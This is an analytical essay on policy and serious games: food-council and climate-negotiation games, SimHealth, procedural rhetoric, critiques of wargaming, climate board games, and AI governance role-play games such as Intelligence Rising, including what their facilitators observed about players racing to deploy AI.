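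The budget also affected what players proposed. In the first workshop each council had 100,000 units of play money a year, and the players argued about costs and tried not to spend it all. They proposed a certification scheme, a community kitchen for parents and children, and a programme to teach children about tea farming. The organisers wanted more inventive ideas, so they raised the budget to a million for the second workshop and later removed the limit. Players then proposed a "Vegetable Dating Service" to connect people with the farmers who grow their vegetables, and a shopping centre full of food activities with a currency that only children could spend. Unlimited money may help players generate ideas, but it prepares them poorly for sitting on a real council.

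### Negotiating past a tipping point

The other game, Tipping Point Negotiations, was first played at the UN climate talks in Bonn in May 2018, and a version called Earth Remembers was played at the COP24 conference in Katowice that December. Milkoreit, a political scientist who led the project at Purdue University in Indiana, had found that 61% of climate negotiators were unfamiliar with the concept of a climate tipping point, and the designers wanted to introduce them to it.

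After a presentation on the science, players take the role of diplomats. Each receives a national budget, a negotiating mandate and information about a country. The game covers 2018 to 2043 in five rounds of five years, imitating the Paris Agreement, under which countries make their own pledges and renew them every five years. In each round, players negotiate face to face and then divide their budgets among four uses: cutting emissions, adapting to climate change, developing technology to remove carbon from the air, and helping other countries pay.

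The facilitators enter these decisions into a simple computer model of the climate and the economy. It calculates the effects on global temperature, economic growth and the probability of passing each tipping point, then rolls digital dice to determine whether one has been passed. The results appear on a large screen before the next round. If a tipping point has been passed, the affected countries get an event card in every later round that describes the damage and its cost to them. A member of the team recounts in The Conversation that, in one session, the card for the United States described flooding along Miami's coast and millions of residents having to move inland.

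| Tipping point | Position in 2018 | What players can experience by 2043 |
|---|---|---|
| Coral reef dieback | Already passed | Costs that nobody can prevent |
| Collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet | Chance below 10% | Collapse, if the dice go against them |
| Loss of Arctic summer sea ice | Chance below 10% | Loss, if the dice go against them |
| Shift of the northern (boreal) forests | No chance at current temperatures | Almost certainly nothing |
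| Change in the Indian summer monsoon | No chance at current temperatures | Almost certainly nothing |

The players then leave their diplomatic roles and form small groups to write stories set in 2118. Each group receives a place, a character and scientific information about the local climate, and imagines how that person lives with the consequences of the tipping points. In one story from Katowice, the people of Fiji lived in part of Australia, which a participant named "Fijiland". The group then discussed the loss of identity, whether Fijiland should be its own nation, and who was to blame.

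Several of these choices carry a message. By starting with the reefs already lost, the designers tell every delegate that tipping points are already causing harm and that some damage can't be negotiated away. They could have given the reefs an 80% chance of dying instead, and players would have spent the first round trying to save them. According to the presentation before the game, scientists believe this threshold has been passed, so the designers were following the science as they understood it, but they chose to start the game there. The storytelling brief works in a similar way because it asks for people who live with the damage, so a group can't easily write about a woman in 2118 who barely notices it.

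Players may also draw a conclusion from the game's length that the designers probably didn't intend. Temperatures are very unlikely to rise far enough by 2043, when the game ends, to endanger the northern forests, so the forests survive every session. A survey of participants suggests that some concluded the forests were safe.

Purdue has described the game's purpose in two different ways. Purdue University's *Breaking Through*, a page about the funding programme behind the project, lists decision support as an objective, with diplomats learning how temperature goals, particularly the 1.5°C target, relate to tipping points. At the game's launch, Purdue University (2018) said it demonstrated the importance of cooperation. A diplomat who uses the game to think through temperature goals might decide that other countries will never cooperate and that hers should spend everything on sea walls.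 The game would then have supported her decision but failed to show her that cooperation matters.

### Two routes from play to policy

The participants in the Kyoto game could set up the council themselves. They included government workers and politicians with some power to make decisions. The game was meant to give them practice, new contacts and a reason to continue, and they could take the first step towards a council by calling a meeting. Mangnus and colleagues report that a few participants emerged as "project champions" who might keep the network going. They also acknowledge a weakness: the process was not tied to any existing policy or shared agenda, which made it less likely that anyone would carry out the plans.

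The climate game has to go through many more steps to affect policy. A player has to take tipping points more seriously and then persuade colleagues in her delegation, who have to persuade other governments. The article in The Conversation expresses only the hope that negotiators would keep the game in mind when they returned to the real discussions. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Three ways games can break sustainability deadlocks* (2022) says that games can change policy only if powerful actors play them. Climate diplomats were hard to recruit because they are short of time, spread around the world and worried about confidentiality. Of the 84 people who took part in the study of the game, only 8% were diplomats, while 37% were scientists and 27% represented non-governmental organisations. Many of the scientists and representatives would have had to influence a diplomat first.

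The routes carry different political risks. A self-selected group in Kyoto might found a council that claims to speak for everyone who eats there. The climate game creates no institutions or binding commitments, but its designers hoped to influence people who negotiate for entire countries, and those countries' citizens would never hear about the game.

### Five lenses for a designer

*Not just playing* organises its principles for designing and evaluating such games around five "lenses", or angles from which to examine a project. All five apply to both games.

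A game's designer needs to be clear about what she hopes will change and why that change looks desirable from where she stands. Social scientists use the term "positionality" for how a person's job, nationality and politics affect what she notices and wants. The climate team thought that international policymakers were ignoring tipping points, and the Kyoto team regarded food councils as a promising form of government. Both positions are defensible, but a delegate from an oil-exporting country or a large importer of food would probably have designed a different game.

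Another lens covers conceptions of the future and "imaginaries", which are pictures of society that many people share and act on. The designer should ask which future she is presenting as given, which she is leaving open, and whose picture it is. Muiderman has studied whether ways of framing the future widen or narrow what governments can do, and the climate game does some of both. Its model represents the future as a set of probabilities that scientists have estimated, while the players decide almost everything about the society of 2118 through storytelling. In Kyoto the participants supplied the visions, which differed widely, but every seed card showed something the researchers already considered good practice.

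A game's beneficiaries, key stakeholders and participants are easy to confuse. The Fijiland story was about the future of Fijians, and a participant in Poland chose the name. Nothing suggests that the group was careless, and the discussion sounds thoughtful, but a designer who claims to be helping people threatened by rising seas should ask whether any of them will take part. Some players in Kyoto told the researchers that they felt uncomfortable representing people who weren't there.

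The politics of game features concerns which actions the rules permit, reward or leave out. Mangnus and colleagues used another game in Kyoto, a digital prototype called Let'sKyoto. Players act as a farmer, a supermarket owner, the owners of a local restaurant and a fast food restaurant, and a rich and a poor consumer. After each round of trading they vote on three policies: investment in more efficient crops, a tax on fast food, or a tax on imported food. A player who thinks poor households need cheaper imports cannot vote for that. Ian Bogost coined the term procedural rhetoric for this kind of persuasion through rules, which works whether or not the designers intended it.

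Evaluation, the remaining lens, requires a designer to decide what would count as success and how to recognise it. The climate project planned to look for changes in how participants think and for long-term effects. In Kyoto, most players said after the game that they would "probably" or "absolutely" join a food policy council if given the chance. Mangnus and colleagues take this as a sign that the game motivated people. It may have, but the first recruits had already chosen to attend a seminar about food policy councils, and a survey taken only after the game can't show how many would have given the same answer beforehand. A designer who has accepted responsibility for her influence should also look for effects she didn't want, such as false comfort about the northern forests.

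The lenses can help designers notice that they are making a choice, but they can't rank the options when the answers conflict. Suppose the designers of the climate game had to choose between a session with ten senior diplomats from rich countries and one with thirty activists from small islands. The need for impact is a reason to choose the diplomats, and concern for the beneficiaries is a reason to choose the activists.

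### The country around the game

A well-designed game can still be wrong for a particular ministry. Vervoort and colleagues think researchers have mostly treated games as self-contained tools and ignored the society around them, so they compare the Netherlands and Japan in their paper on gaming and anticipatory governance. They propose three factors that could explain why games catch on in some places and not others.

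In some government cultures, officials have little room to change their goals or are used to treating the future as something to predict, so they may see no reason to experiment with it. The game industry may also lack relevant experience, since a country can have excellent commercial studios that never work with its policymakers. Attitudes to games differ too, and in some settings an invitation to play may sound frivolous.

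The Kyoto project involved all three factors. Participants had mixed opinions of government, and many doubted that it was able or willing to help, which may make a council of citizens more attractive and official support for it less likely. Students at a Dutch arts university built Let'sKyoto, beginning with a week-long game-making event, so some of the project's design skills came from the Netherlands, the other country in the comparison. The researchers chose cards for the council game partly because people of any age or background could play with them. These examples come from a single city, and we can't tell from them which factor matters most. *Cities beyond Tomorrow*, Mangnus's doctoral thesis, concludes more generally that the wider process of change around an exercise determines how easily a community can adopt the resulting plans.

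FuturGov, a game made inside government by the European Union, grew out of a study of how social, political and technological trends could produce new models of government. According to *Playable Policy Design*, a review of the game, its makers wanted the public to become better at using ideas about the future and to understand how political institutions work. They also wanted to collect citizens' views for use in policy.

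Unlike the Kyoto team, an institution that runs its own game has an obvious place to send the results. But if a session teaches citizens to think about government through the scenarios of an EU study and then asks for their opinions, those opinions will partly reflect the scenarios. Officials could reduce this problem by asking for views before and after play and reporting both.

### Letting players rewrite the rules

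If a designer's rules favour some conclusions, one remedy is to let players change the rules. *Playing against the rules* takes up Lerner and Secondo's argument about participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend part of a public budget. The argument is that a game can transform an institution only if participants can shape its rules, because otherwise the game will repeat the distribution of power in everyday politics. The paper also draws on Mary Flanagan's idea of critical play, in which people raise social or political questions by playing against the intent of the rules.

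Players who tested the Let'sKyoto prototype suggested limiting how much food local farms could produce, penalizing waste, and adding roles for big buyers such as schools and hospitals. They also wanted the game to include Kyoto's shrinking population. The production limit is the most interesting suggestion, because without it players could tax imports and never discover that local farms cannot feed the city. Most of the participants were sympathetic to local food, but they still noticed that the prototype's rules favored it.

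Designers already revise rules between sessions, as they did when they changed the budget in Kyoto. *New Insights, New Rules* (Ampatzidou, Vervoort and colleagues, 2022) examines the repeated redesign of an urban planning game as a subject in its own right. Letting players revise the rules would make a game's politics more visible, since they would have to argue about the rules openly.

Some rules are not suitable for players to rewrite. Players can sensibly debate who gets a vote, what counts as winning or which policies are available, but if they voted to make the Antarctic ice sheet indestructible, the climate game would no longer represent the real climate. Rewriting rules also takes time, and diplomats who can barely spare an afternoon are unlikely to spend half of it on redesign. The weakest players may not benefit either, because a confident official may dominate a discussion about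 rules as easily as any other meeting.

### What 287 climate games invite players to do

Most published climate games have little to do with ministries or summits. *Beyond awareness* (Moossdorff and Vervoort, 2026) examines how 287 of them, including commercial and educational board, video and role-playing games, invite people to care for the future. It follows the political theorists Berenice Fisher and Joan Tronto in defining care broadly, as everything people do to maintain, continue and repair their world. Tronto divides care into four steps: noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, doing the work, and checking whether the work helped. Each step requires a skill, which she thinks people improve with practice. Moossdorff and Vervoort think games could provide some of that practice, since many consist of maintaining and repairing something.

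They sort the games into five types. Systems management games offer many ways to care over a long period, but very abstractly. Experience games focus on emotions and cover a shorter time. Knowledge games let players control how well they do, but involve little care or imagination of the future. Casual games are practical but have little depth. In backdrop games, the changed climate is only scenery, and players have no direct way to care for it.

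By this scheme, Tipping Point Negotiations looks like an unusual hybrid. Its diplomatic rounds, with budgets and a global thermometer, resemble systems management, and its stories of 2118 resemble an experience game, except that they take place a century away. The designers seem to have been trying to combine the long view of systems management with the emotional force of an experience game. The Food Policy Council Simulator gives players practice at several of Tronto's steps, from choosing a neglected issue to repairing a failed plan, although players learn whether a plan helped from a die roll instead of from the people it was meant to help.

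Moossdorff and Vervoort surveyed what the games let players do and did not measure whether anybody became more caring. Their study supports the claim that there are unused possibilities in game design, but it does not show whether using them would work. An earlier review of 150 climate games by Fernández Galeote and Hamari found that little in them was easy to transfer to real life.

Care is also a more political goal than it sounds, because a designer who invites players to care has to decide whose needs the game shows. Moossdorff and Vervoort give the example of a ban on all petrol cars, which might show care for the atmosphere but feel careless to someone who needs a car to get to work and cannot afford another. They cite the game designer Paolo Pedercini, who has made a similar point that city-building games hide or rule out some ways of providing for people, and that the burdens fall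 on groups the player may never see.

### Open aims and missing mandates

Being open about a political aim helps the players. A delegate who knows that the organisers want more cooperation can discount what she experiences, ask what they left out, or decline to play. Vervoort and his co-authors can add that refusing to declare an aim is worse, because if every game with influence is political, the organisers still steer the players but without warning them.

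But players can know what a designer wants without knowing how the game produces it. A delegate may read that the game is about cooperation and not know that the ice sheet's chance of collapse starts below 10%, or how quickly the model raises it. She would need to see those numbers and have someone explain what would have happened with different ones. Players may also leave out the declared aim when they describe the game to others. If she tells a colleague that "the ice sheet went in 2040 when we played it through", the colleague learns the result but not that the designers wanted players to be alarmed.

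In *Imagination Infrastructuring for Real and Virtual Worlds*, an essay on games and public imagination, Vervoort distinguishes steering from manipulation. He criticises "gamification", the use of points and competition to make dull activities more fun, as cynical and manipulative, and prefers games that engage people's identities, values and desires for change. This distinction doesn't settle which games are manipulative. A story about a player's own grandchildren in a flooded town engages her values far more deeply than points do, and may be harder to resist for that reason. Whether the story is manipulative depends on whether she can question it afterwards, so the debrief is more important in an openly political game than in any other.

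Whether these games have a mandate to change policy is a harder question. The Mellon Foundation and a Purdue research institute supported the climate game, and a Japanese research institute supported the one in Kyoto. *Not just playing* had support from an EU-funded project and carries the usual notice that the views are the authors' own and that the European Commission is not liable for them. Grants like these pay for research but don't authorise anyone to change a city's institutions or a diplomat's priorities.

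UNDP, the UN's development agency, made *Futures Simulation*, a game about food and nutrition, with the UN's food agency. Both agencies answer to member governments, so they have a better claim to a mandate than any university team. Yet UNDP presents the game as a way for participants to test strategies and policy choices under different assumptions, and doesn't mention politics.

The authors answer the mandate question by placing responsibility on designers, supported by the lenses on participants and evaluation. This guides a designer who has already decided to intervene, but it doesn't establish who could stop her. One could answer on their behalf that nobody needs a mandate to persuade. Environmental groups and industry lobbyists attend every climate summit without one, and delegates know how to treat them. The Kyoto players were free to go home and forget about the council, and the city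 could have ignored any council they founded.

This reply works for someone whom everyone recognises as an advocate. It is weaker for a team that arrives with three universities' names, a climate model and a presentation on the science, because players have good reason to trust them more than a lobbyist. Designers who rely on that authority owe their players extra safeguards. They could publish the model's starting odds and have somebody outside the team evaluate the game. They could also invite a critic to choose the opening position for one session, perhaps one in which the reefs are still alive, and let the players compare the two futures.

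## The case that games argue for their makers

Critics think players absorb the designer's assumptions in most policy games, including games with no political aim. They argue that a designer has to decide what causes what before play begins, and that players discover those decisions during the game and may mistake them for facts about the world. A climate team that publishes its model's starting odds guards against players absorbing those odds without noticing.

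### Persuasion through rules

Ian Bogost, a game designer and scholar, supplied much of the theory behind this objection in his book *Persuasive Games* (2007). Its chapter *Procedural Rhetoric* defines the term as the practice of using processes persuasively. For example, a designer who thinks the fast-food business depends on corruption can argue this without saying it in words, by building a game in which a fast-food company fails unless the player running it is corrupt.

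Bogost's main example is *The McDonald's Videogame*, by the Italian group Molleindustria. The player tries to keep a company alive by managing its pastures, slaughterhouse, restaurant and head office all at once. Farmland is scarce, and to get more she has to bribe a local government or bulldoze rainforest. Environmental groups then complain or sue, and she can reduce the complaints by corrupting a climatologist. She can't meet the restaurant's demand for beef without growth hormones, which anger health campaigners.

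Bogost compares this to an enthymeme, an argument that leaves a step for the audience to supply. The player supplies the step by acting, within limits that the rules impose. This works only if the player can fail. Bogost's example of a weak design is Freaky Flakes, an online activity meant to teach children about advertisers' tricks by letting them design a cereal box. Every box gets the same praise, even one that pairs a superhero with a princess ring. He would prefer a version in which simulated children buy some boxes and ignore others, so that the player works out the advertisers' logic by trying to sell more cereal.

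Policy games usually have that kind of feedback. In the invented virus game, infections triple in any turn without border controls. A player who wants few infections must close the border, and after two turns she will have seen the policy succeed, but her only evidence for it is the designer's rule. If another designer had decided that closed borders delay an outbreak by a week and cut off medical supplies, the same player would have ended up favouring open ones. She could at least compare either rule with past epidemics, but there are no past cases to compare with a rule about AGI.

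Bogost calls procedural rhetoric a promising way to make claims about how things work, but he notes in *The Rhetoric of Video Games* (2008) that some designers make such claims inadvertently. Critics can therefore accept that a designer is sincere and still object to the game's rules.

### SimHealth

In 1992 the Markle Foundation, an American non-profit, asked Maxis, the company behind the city-building game SimCity, to simulate the US health system. According to *SimHealth*, The Obscuritory's history of the resulting game, Maxis launched it on Capitol Hill in November 1993, during the fight over President Clinton's health reform, and sent copies to Congress and the White House. The marketing called it "a tool for national debate".

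Players first declare their values on two scales, from liberty to equality and from community to efficiency. They spend limited political capital on reforms ranging from small tax changes to nationalising the insurance industry. They regain capital as national policy moves closer to their declared values, and an election every two years tests whether they have kept their promises. Graphs and a small town show the results. For instance, a residential street turns into a shantytown if patients have to pay more out of pocket.

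The designers knew that people would suspect a hidden agenda. John Hiles, who led the team, thought that experts and the public would reject a game that concealed its biases. Players could therefore open a menu and change the game's assumptions, but the menu included only some of the important ones.

| Part of the game | What a player could change | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Her own position on each scale | The premise that more liberty means less equality, and more community means less efficiency |
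| Projections | Many of the numbers behind the simulation | The structure that turned those numbers into results |
| Political capital | Whether to play with it at all | When switched on, a penalty for straying from her declared values |
| Reform plans | Which real or invented plan to try | The game's descriptions of the real plans |

Paul Starr, a sociologist who had worked on the Clinton plan in the White House, objected to the game's value scales in a magazine essay, *Seductions of Sim* (1994). Canada's national health insurance seems to serve equality by covering everyone, and liberty by letting people choose their doctor and change jobs without losing cover. A player who admires it for both reasons can't show that on a scale that sets the two values against each other. Starr thought a central task of policy was to make progress on several values together, and the designers had ruled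 that out before play began.

He also found plain mistakes in SimHealth, such as confusing managed care with managed competition, and a person's share of an insurance premium with her share of the bill for treatment. The effects on public opinion in the game seemed arbitrary to him. Players could alter some assumptions, but nobody explained the model clearly. Starr thought the designers could fix the value scales and the misinformation. The bigger problem, he thought, was that they claimed to simulate the effects of real proposals, which the game could not do. He concluded that it had no value in assessing health reform. Yet he detected no particular political bias, which complicates the charge that games argue for their makers. The value scales favored neither Democrats nor Republicans. They were a convenient way to keep score, and players who looked only for partisan bias would have missed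 them.

Starr was not a neutral reviewer, because he had worked on a plan that the game misdescribed. The Obscuritory considers some of his criticisms overstated, because SimHealth was meant to convey the outlines of the issue, not the precision a presidential adviser would want. According to the manual, the game could not predict what a policy would do, and players should check the assumptions behind any claim to have proved a point with it. Hiles compared the game to a hurricane simulator, which can't predict whether a storm will hit Florida next year but can show what might follow if one did. RAND now defends its AGI games in almost the same way.

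The disclaimers did not prevent confusion. At a talk in 1995, after Hiles had been explaining how SimHealth worked, an audience member asked him how the game would forecast a recent Medicare proposal. People who can load a real politician's plan by name will want to know what would happen if it passed.

SimCity worried Starr less, because its numbers were obviously made up, though it also rests on economic theory. It assumes that a city exports 70% of its industrial output and consumes 70% of its commercial output, so a young city with few residents has to start with factories. When Starr complained that the game seemed biased against mixing homes with businesses, his eleven-year-old daughter told him, "It's just the way the game works." A White House colleague had recently given him similar advice. Starr disliked an assumption made by economists at the Congressional Budget Office (CBO),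 who estimate what a bill would cost, and the colleague told him not to waste his breath.

### Accept the model, refuse it or question it

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, discussed Starr's essay in The American Prospect in 1997. She calls the colleague's attitude "simulation resignation", meaning that people go along with a model, even a wrong one, because they need it to get anything done. She describes the opposite extreme as "simulation denial", which she saw in some MIT physicists who thought students should measure real objects and not simulate them. Turkle wants people to learn to question a simulation as they would a written text, by asking who made it and why, and she wants designers to make that easier.

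Her example of someone without this skill is Marcia, a tenth grader who was proud of her SimCity play and recited her ten most useful rules of "Sim". The sixth was "Raising taxes always leads to riots." Turkle thought Marcia had no way of asking how to rewrite the game so that higher taxes led to higher productivity and social harmony. But Marcia called it a rule of Sim, and perhaps she knew that real cities are different. One teenager's list is weak evidence that players confuse the game with real cities. It better supports the narrower claim that people can become very good at a game without thinking about how else its designer could have written it.

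Officials have reasons to resist both resignation and denial. A ministry that rejects all games will avoid bad rules, but it will also miss discoveries that depend very little on the rules, such as the finding in RAND Europe's exercises that there was no agreed threshold for a national emergency. If it instead accepts whatever happens in a game, it is relying on the designer's judgement rather than its own. Turkle's alternative takes work and requires access to the model, which SimHealth's players had only in part.

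### Objections from inside wargaming

Some of the toughest critics of wargames have been people who had worked with them. In *Crisis games 27 years later*, Levine, Schelling and Jones (1991) reprinted the drafts they had exchanged at RAND in 1964. Schelling defended the games by arguing that separate teams misread and surprise one another in ways that no lone analyst can reproduce. Levine was more concerned with how people would use the results.

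He feared that players who spend hours inside one scenario find it more real than the scenarios they didn't play, and so start to see a plausible story as probable. He also thought games combined "ersatz history" with "ersatz people", because the opening situation departs from real events and the players differ from the leaders they portray. He therefore doubted that games could even produce hypotheses worth testing. He warned that if someone writes up a result in language that could pass for a confirmed policy conclusion, "there is a substantial chance that it will be so read".

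People can mistake what happened in a game for policy advice without acting in bad faith. A note that players restored order by closing the ports can easily reach a minister as advice to close them. The mistake matters more when the audience is more important, as with Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack on the United States.

William Jones answered the objection about history by suggesting that designers start a game from today's news and add only future equipment, because quarrels such as the one between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus tend to last. He claimed only that he could think of worse procedures, such as refighting the last war. RAND's Infinite Potential games roughly follow this approach. The method is weakest when the new equipment changes the quarrels themselves, as many people expect AGI to do. It also does nothing about the difference between the players and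 the people they represent, such as a former official playing the president.

Two RAND divisions ran Cold War games in the 1950s and got very different results. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists showed restraint. An official who had seen only one division's results could have drawn a confident lesson about nuclear war. The contrast doesn't isolate the effect of the rules, because the divisions had different people as well as different game designs.

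Other distortions come from the people around the designer. In *Your Boss, Players, and Sponsor*, Downes-Martin (2014) draws on more than thirty years of wargaming, most recently at the US Naval War College. He calls the game director's superiors, the senior players and the sponsor "the three witches", after *Macbeth*, because a game can't succeed without them but they can also ruin it. They are rarely experts in game design, and some have already decided on the answer.

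Downes-Martin saw a superior and a member of the sponsor's staff override the director and change a major game halfway through. Nobody could then relate events before the change to those after it, and the sponsor lost information he needed. In another game, a retired three-star officer leading a team redesigned the exercise during play, and the director lacked the skill and the nerve to stop him. On a third occasion, the sponsor's staff briefed Downes-Martin on their boss's top priority. He insisted on meeting the boss, who flatly contradicted them.

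These are one man's recollections, so they can show that such interference happens but not how often. He also gives a reason to expect it. The physicist David Goodstein found that in nearly all cases of scientific fraud, the culprits thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expects to reproduce an experiment exactly. Downes-Martin thinks all of this may be true of the people with power over an important wargame.

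His main remedy is an in-person interview with the sponsor that lasts about an hour. The director asks what the sponsor wants, why he wants it, why he doesn't have it already, and when he is due to leave his post. She turns the answers into a short paper, which the sponsor corrects or signs. She then recruits senior players who agree to play the game as designed. If her superiors order a change partway through, she records in the final report who wanted it and how it affected the results.

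This protects the game from meddling, but it also protects the sponsor's objectives, which may be the source of the bias. Downes-Martin illustrates the interview with a real game about launching troops from bases at sea. Most of the sponsor's answers were advantages of sea bases: they are easier to disperse, reduce dependence on other countries, and speed up the movement of forces. A director could follow every step of the procedure and produce an excellent game that persuades admirals to buy sea bases. Downes-Martin knows that some sponsors want to advocate a preconceived answer, and he relies on the director to recognise and stand up to them.

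### Climate boards, open data and AI governance

Commercial board games have no sponsor of that kind, but their rules still reflect views about policy. In *Learning through play*, Dunlop, Joucoski and Sandbhor examined the five board games about climate change that they found on sale in Britain. They played each game with friends and family, then studied its rules, board, cards and winning conditions to see how the designer had represented climate change and the possible responses to it.

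| Game | How players win | What money does |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon City Zero | Together, by cutting a city's carbon emissions to net zero | Pays for making the city greener |
| Catan: New Energies | By being first to ten points, which come from cities, renewable power plants and cleaning up pollution | Resources limit what a player can do |
| Daybreak | Together, by removing more carbon than they emit and surviving one last round of crises | Players don't need any |
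| Kyoto | By having the most points, provided the climate conference succeeds | Adds to a player's score and pays for research |
| Tipping Point | By having the most developed and populated city | Cash flow determines which actions are possible |

In four of the five games, players can do only what their money or resources allow. Dunlop and colleagues think this makes the existing economic system look like a fact of nature. Most of the games also start every player in the same position, although real countries differ greatly in wealth and past emissions. In Daybreak, by contrast, the United States, China, the European Union and the rest of the world begin with different energy supplies and numbers of communities in crisis. The designers of the other games could have done the same.

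Daybreak has its own procedural rhetoric. Because the game has no budget, ambitious climate programmes look available to any government that wants them, and a finance minister might say that the designers had removed the main difficulty. Dunlop and her colleagues, who openly describe their interest in colonial history and environmental justice, like Daybreak best of the five games. Someone more worried about public debt would probably have ranked them differently. Their study is three researchers' reading of the games, and they point out that players may not accept what they find in the rules.

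Datopolis, the Open Data Institute's board game about data policy, is a clearer case of advocacy. Nesta describes a competitive game in which players have individual missions, trade with one another and place tiles. They learn, among other things, that working in silos is dangerous and that sharing information is valuable. Trading games tend to reward trading, so players are unlikely to learn the opposite. A sceptic about open data could test the design by checking whether a player can win by keeping information private, or lose by releasing medical records that should have stayed closed. Nesta admires Datopolis but warns that the assumptions in any game are subjective and can be biased.

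In the browser game *AI Governance Strategy Game*, the designer settles much of the argument before the player makes a choice. In the opening text, great powers and AI companies are racing to develop AGI. The player is the hero and must allocate the world's resources so that humanity survives. The dangers are misuse, misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend), and gradual disempowerment (people slowly losing control of their societies to machines).

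The player can choose how difficult the world is and how much support she has won. Then she picks a global strategy, the institutions to carry it out, regulations to give the institutions "teeth", and technical controls to monitor AI systems. Players can disagree about nearly everything within that sequence. One might favour a strict international agency and another a looser arrangement. But somebody who thinks that AGI is a distant prospect, or that a powerful world regulator would be more dangerous than the technology, has to set that view aside to play. So does somebody who doubts that any one person could allocate global resources. The game is a reasonable lesson in how the parts of a governance plan might fit together, but its results could not support the claim that the world needs such a plan, because every player starts from that premise.

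### Can players argue back?

Defenders of games can reply that written reports and official forecasts contain assumptions too, so replacing a game with a forecast does not avoid them. Starr would agree, and he devotes much of his essay to the CBO. The CBO estimated that the Clinton plan would add $70 billion to the federal deficit in the years before 2004, partly because it expected larger savings to go to state and local governments. It also assumed that the plan's caps on insurance premiums would be completely effective, which helped the president. The deficit figure made the front pages, but few readers knew what had gone into it.

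A policy game's assumptions can be harder to challenge than those of a model or a report. Professionals scrutinise the CBO's models, and opponents in a policy dispute often bring their own simulations, but policy games seldom face a rival game from the other side. Readers can also reject one claim in a report and accept the rest, whereas a player who disagrees with the rule about borders must still take her next turn under it. She may also trust her result more than something she read, because she worked for it.

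She can, however, say aloud that the rule is wrong. Richard Duke designed a computer-assisted game for the city council of Lansing, Michigan, in 1964. Thirty years later he told Starr that he had little interest in simulations that hide their model, and his work had moved towards role-play in which people deal with each other. In a matrix game, players dispute what would happen as part of every move. Even in a more rigid format, an epidemiologist who hears that infections have tripled can ask the facilitator why.

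This works when the player knows the subject and the facilitator is free to change the ruling. It fails in a browser game, which has no facilitator. It can also go wrong when the objector is too powerful. Downes-Martin's retired officer damaged the game by contesting its rules. A director can reduce that risk by writing the objection down, finishing the turn, and replaying it later under the objector's preferred rule. If the outcome changes, everyone learns how much it depended on the rule. Sessions rarely have time for many replays, so the director still has to decide whose objections deserve one.

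It also helps when a game's argument is easy to see. Grand Text Auto (2008), a blog about digital media, reads Starr's story about his daughter differently, arguing that when she said this was just how the game worked, she showed that she understood how the simulation operated. Bogost likewise thinks players can understand, evaluate and debate the claims in a game. *The McDonald's Videogame* fits his view because its message is blunt enough that a defender of the company would know what to dispute.

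But players can see a rule and still not challenge it. Every SimHealth player had access to the menu, but The Obscuritory found that getting through it took considerable patience. In Kyoto, someone who has done nothing for the climate can win as long as the conference succeeds. The rulebook describes the game as satirical, but Dunlop and colleagues suspect that the satire is too well hidden. Starr's daughter may have understood the rule and seen no reason to object to it.

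Omissions are even harder to challenge, because players have nothing to point to. Dunlop and colleagues suggest that designers supply debrief questions, including what players know about climate change that the game leaves out. A diplomat from a small island state might notice at once that Kyoto has no role for her country, although such states were prominent in the real negotiations. Players who had learned about those negotiations from the game would probably be unable to answer the debrief question.

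## How far the rules and the referee decide the result

Critics of a policy game usually have to guess at the designer's influence from the rulebook. For Intelligence Rising, a role-play game about AI, they can also consult a list published by the people who ran it. The list describes what kept happening in play and, for most items, names the rule or game piece involved.

### Four teams and a technology tree

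Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk first tried an unstructured AI role-play in July 2017. Avin later developed it with James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants. In the free-form games, players chose their own roles and could attempt any action, and the facilitator decided what happened as a result. One game ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1% and China preparing to found a small city on Mars. The designers admitted that results depended heavily on the facilitator's view of the world, and they gave the game a structure at workshops in Oxford in 2019 and 2020.

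Gruetzemacher and colleagues say the game is meant to explore plausible AI futures and to raise awareness of catastrophic and existential risks (those to whole societies or to humanity's survival). It is meant, then, as both foresight and advocacy. These aims can conflict when designers write the rules, because a rule that makes disaster likely helps to raise awareness but narrows the range of futures that players explore.

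Four teams usually play: the United States, China, an American technology company such as Alphabet or Microsoft, and a Chinese one such as Tencent or Baidu. A turn covers two years. Each team writes up to two policy actions in its own words and decides where to use its AI research capacity, without knowing what the others have chosen. A team can keep either decision secret. The facilitator then works out all the results at once.

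Research moves teams up a technology tree with four levels and two lanes. One lane covers language and modelling the world, and the other covers systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex surroundings. Radically transformative AI is at the top of the tree, and it would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

The facilitator tracks each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power. Policy actions change these scores, which affect whether later actions succeed. Global stability starts at seven out of ten. New AI products create "concerns", harms such as disinformation that reduce stability unless somebody deals with them. Each team has its own victory conditions, and under some conditions everybody loses.

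Three other rules use dice or secret choices. The United States holds an election every second turn, and the facilitator settles it with a die roll after considering unrest and the economy. If teams sign an AI treaty, the facilitator can run a defection check, asking each party in secret whether it will comply. When a team deploys radically transformative AI, a safety check determines whether the system is safe. If any system is unsafe, the story ends badly for everyone.

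### Forty-three games, partly from memory

Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours of play. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not run any of the games, then led them through a structured exercise to find out what they had learned. Each facilitator reread notes from his own games and listed what decision-makers ought to know, what kept recurring and how his own views had changed. The three then sorted their answers into groups on a shared digital whiteboard and agreed on a label for each group.

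They sorted the recurring patterns into twelve groups. Teams spy on one another constantly and often condemn in public what they do in secret. Companies tell governments that AI safety is vital but neglect it themselves as the race tightens. Governments seldom act on a problem before it arises. By the fourth turn, stability has typically dropped to two or three. In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacks the leader to stop it from finishing. In about a third of the more recent games, China's players invaded Taiwan, mainly to get its chip factories.

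No team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered this choice in almost every game and many of the players knew the safety arguments well. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that in some games players paused AI development earlier, before any team had reached the top level, and that such pauses often prevented a catastrophe. The timing may partly explain why players paused earlier but not at the last step. Teams often reached the top level on the final turn, so a team that waited had no later turn in which to benefit, whereas a real company would still exist the following year.

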